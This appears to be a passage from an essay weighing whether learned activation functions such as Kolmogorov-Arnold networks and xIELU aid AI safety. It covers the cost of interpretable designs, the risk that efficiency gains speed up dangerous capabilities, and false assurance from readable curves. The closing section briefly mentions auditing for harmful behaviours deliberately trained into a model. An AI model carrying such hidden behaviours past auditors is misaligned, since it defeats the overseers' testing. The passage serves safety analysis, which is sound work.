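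The US proposals of late 2026 also concentrate on testing. Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Liability could indirectly encourage interpretable design, because a developer that has to pay for accidents has more reason to invest in preventing them. But it would do so only if interpretable design helped prevent accidents, and a developer could instead try to prevent them by studying a standard model more carefully.

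### Safety researchers

Safety researchers currently have the most to gain from learned activation functions and the least to lose, because they don't have to sell their models and usually work with small ones. Training one of the 286-million-parameter models on about 1.3 billion tokens takes 43 minutes at the standard model's speed and 76 minutes at the rational model's. A researcher can easily accept an extra half hour.

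Alves and Vicente suggest treating Kolmogorov-Arnold networks as experimental components for studying what feed-forward layers learn, and advise against using them as drop-in replacements for standard layers.

Leike would accept a much higher tax for AI systems that do alignment research. Suppose the alignment research for a new model would cost 1% as much as developing the model. A tax of 1,000% raises this to 11%, which a developer might still pay. A 75% tax, like the one in the worked example, raises it only to 1.75%. Leike concludes that such a system could be acceptable even if it were 10 or 100 times as expensive to run, although long delays would still be a problem because safety research has to keep up with capabilities.

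This argument supports building a special research model with learned functions if those functions make the model's work easier to trust. Studying that model would help people understand the standard models that customers use only if the findings also apply to those models, which a laboratory using both would have to check separately.

### Faster capabilities

If a learned activation function makes training more efficient, promoting it for safety could also speed up dangerous capabilities. When Kolmogorov-Arnold networks appeared, the LessWrong user Morphism asked whether the paper by Liu and colleagues was a "massive exfohazard", meaning information that is dangerous to spread. Mateusz Bagiński replied that Max Tegmark, one of the paper's authors, would probably see a net benefit in architectures that were both more powerful and more interpretable. Another user, momom2, thought there was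 no danger because the paper didn't show that these networks could replace ordinary ones.

The later results for language models support momom2's view of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, but the objection applies better to xIELU and similar functions. Suppose such a function reduces the compute needed for training by 15%. Gan's formula, with k = 0.85, then gives a takeoff of about 17.1 months instead of 18. Near full speed in that model, each month cut from the takeoff adds about 0.083 to the cumulative hazard, so the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to almost 77%. The exact numbers depend on Gan's assumptions, but under those assumptions the function would have to make the model safer by nearly two percentage points to offset the added risk.

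One reply is that developers will adopt efficient functions anyway, since xIELU and PolyNorm are public and companies need no safety argument to use something that saves money. This reply is persuasive for functions that already exist, but less so for new research to invent better ones. Another possible reply draws on Gan's finding that laboratories would slow down if they all published their capability research at once, because none could then get ahead. Publishing a single activation function doesn't create that situation, since laboratories keep most of their other discoveries private.

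The cost objection applies to learned activation functions that slow training, because competition discourages developers from using them. The capabilities objection applies to functions that speed training up, which may spread quickly and increase the risk. Either kind needs a measurable safety benefit to be worth promoting as a safety measure, and developing a more efficient function without one is ordinary capabilities research.

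### False assurance

Readable curves could also make people trust a model more than they should. Alves and Vicente's work shows how easily this can happen, even to careful researchers. Their earlier draft reported that four basic shapes accounted for 99.9% of the variation among the curves of trained networks but only 82.3% for untrained networks, which suggested that training had simplified the curves. They couldn't reproduce the 82.3% figure, and found that the shapes also account for 99.9% of the variation in untrained networks with the coarse grid.

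They also found that some of their code computed the safe denominator of rational functions wrongly, with an absolute value around each term instead of the whole sum:

correct: 1 + |b₀x + b₁x² + …|

mistaken: 1 + |b₀||x| + |b₁||x|² + …

With b₀ = 1, b₁ = −1, no further terms and x = 1, the correct denominator is 1 and the mistaken one is 3. An auditor who applied the correct formula to coefficients from a model with this error would have drawn a curve three times too high at that point. Alves and Vicente excluded all the affected results. A company under pressure to release a model might not notice such an error, because the mistaken curve looks as smooth as the correct one.

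In a race, false assurance from an interpretable design could leave an AI system more dangerous than it would have been without that design. Suppose a team in the model of Armstrong and colleagues has a safety level of 0.9 and wrongly believes that readable curves have raised it to 0.91. The team may then cut other precautions by 0.01 to gain speed, which lowers its true safety level to 0.89 while it believes the level is back at 0.9.

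A learned curve needs testing before it is useful as evidence. The usual reply is that partial understanding is better than none, and that every interpretability method can mislead. Sparse autoencoders, for example, can find plausible features in networks with random weights, which is a good reason to hold all methods to the same standard. Developers can reduce the danger of being misled by comparing trained networks with untrained ones and by asking auditors to find harmful behaviours deliberately trained into a model. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could run such tests inside a company. Until learned curves help auditors pass these tests, using them gives a developer no grounds for relaxing any other precaution.
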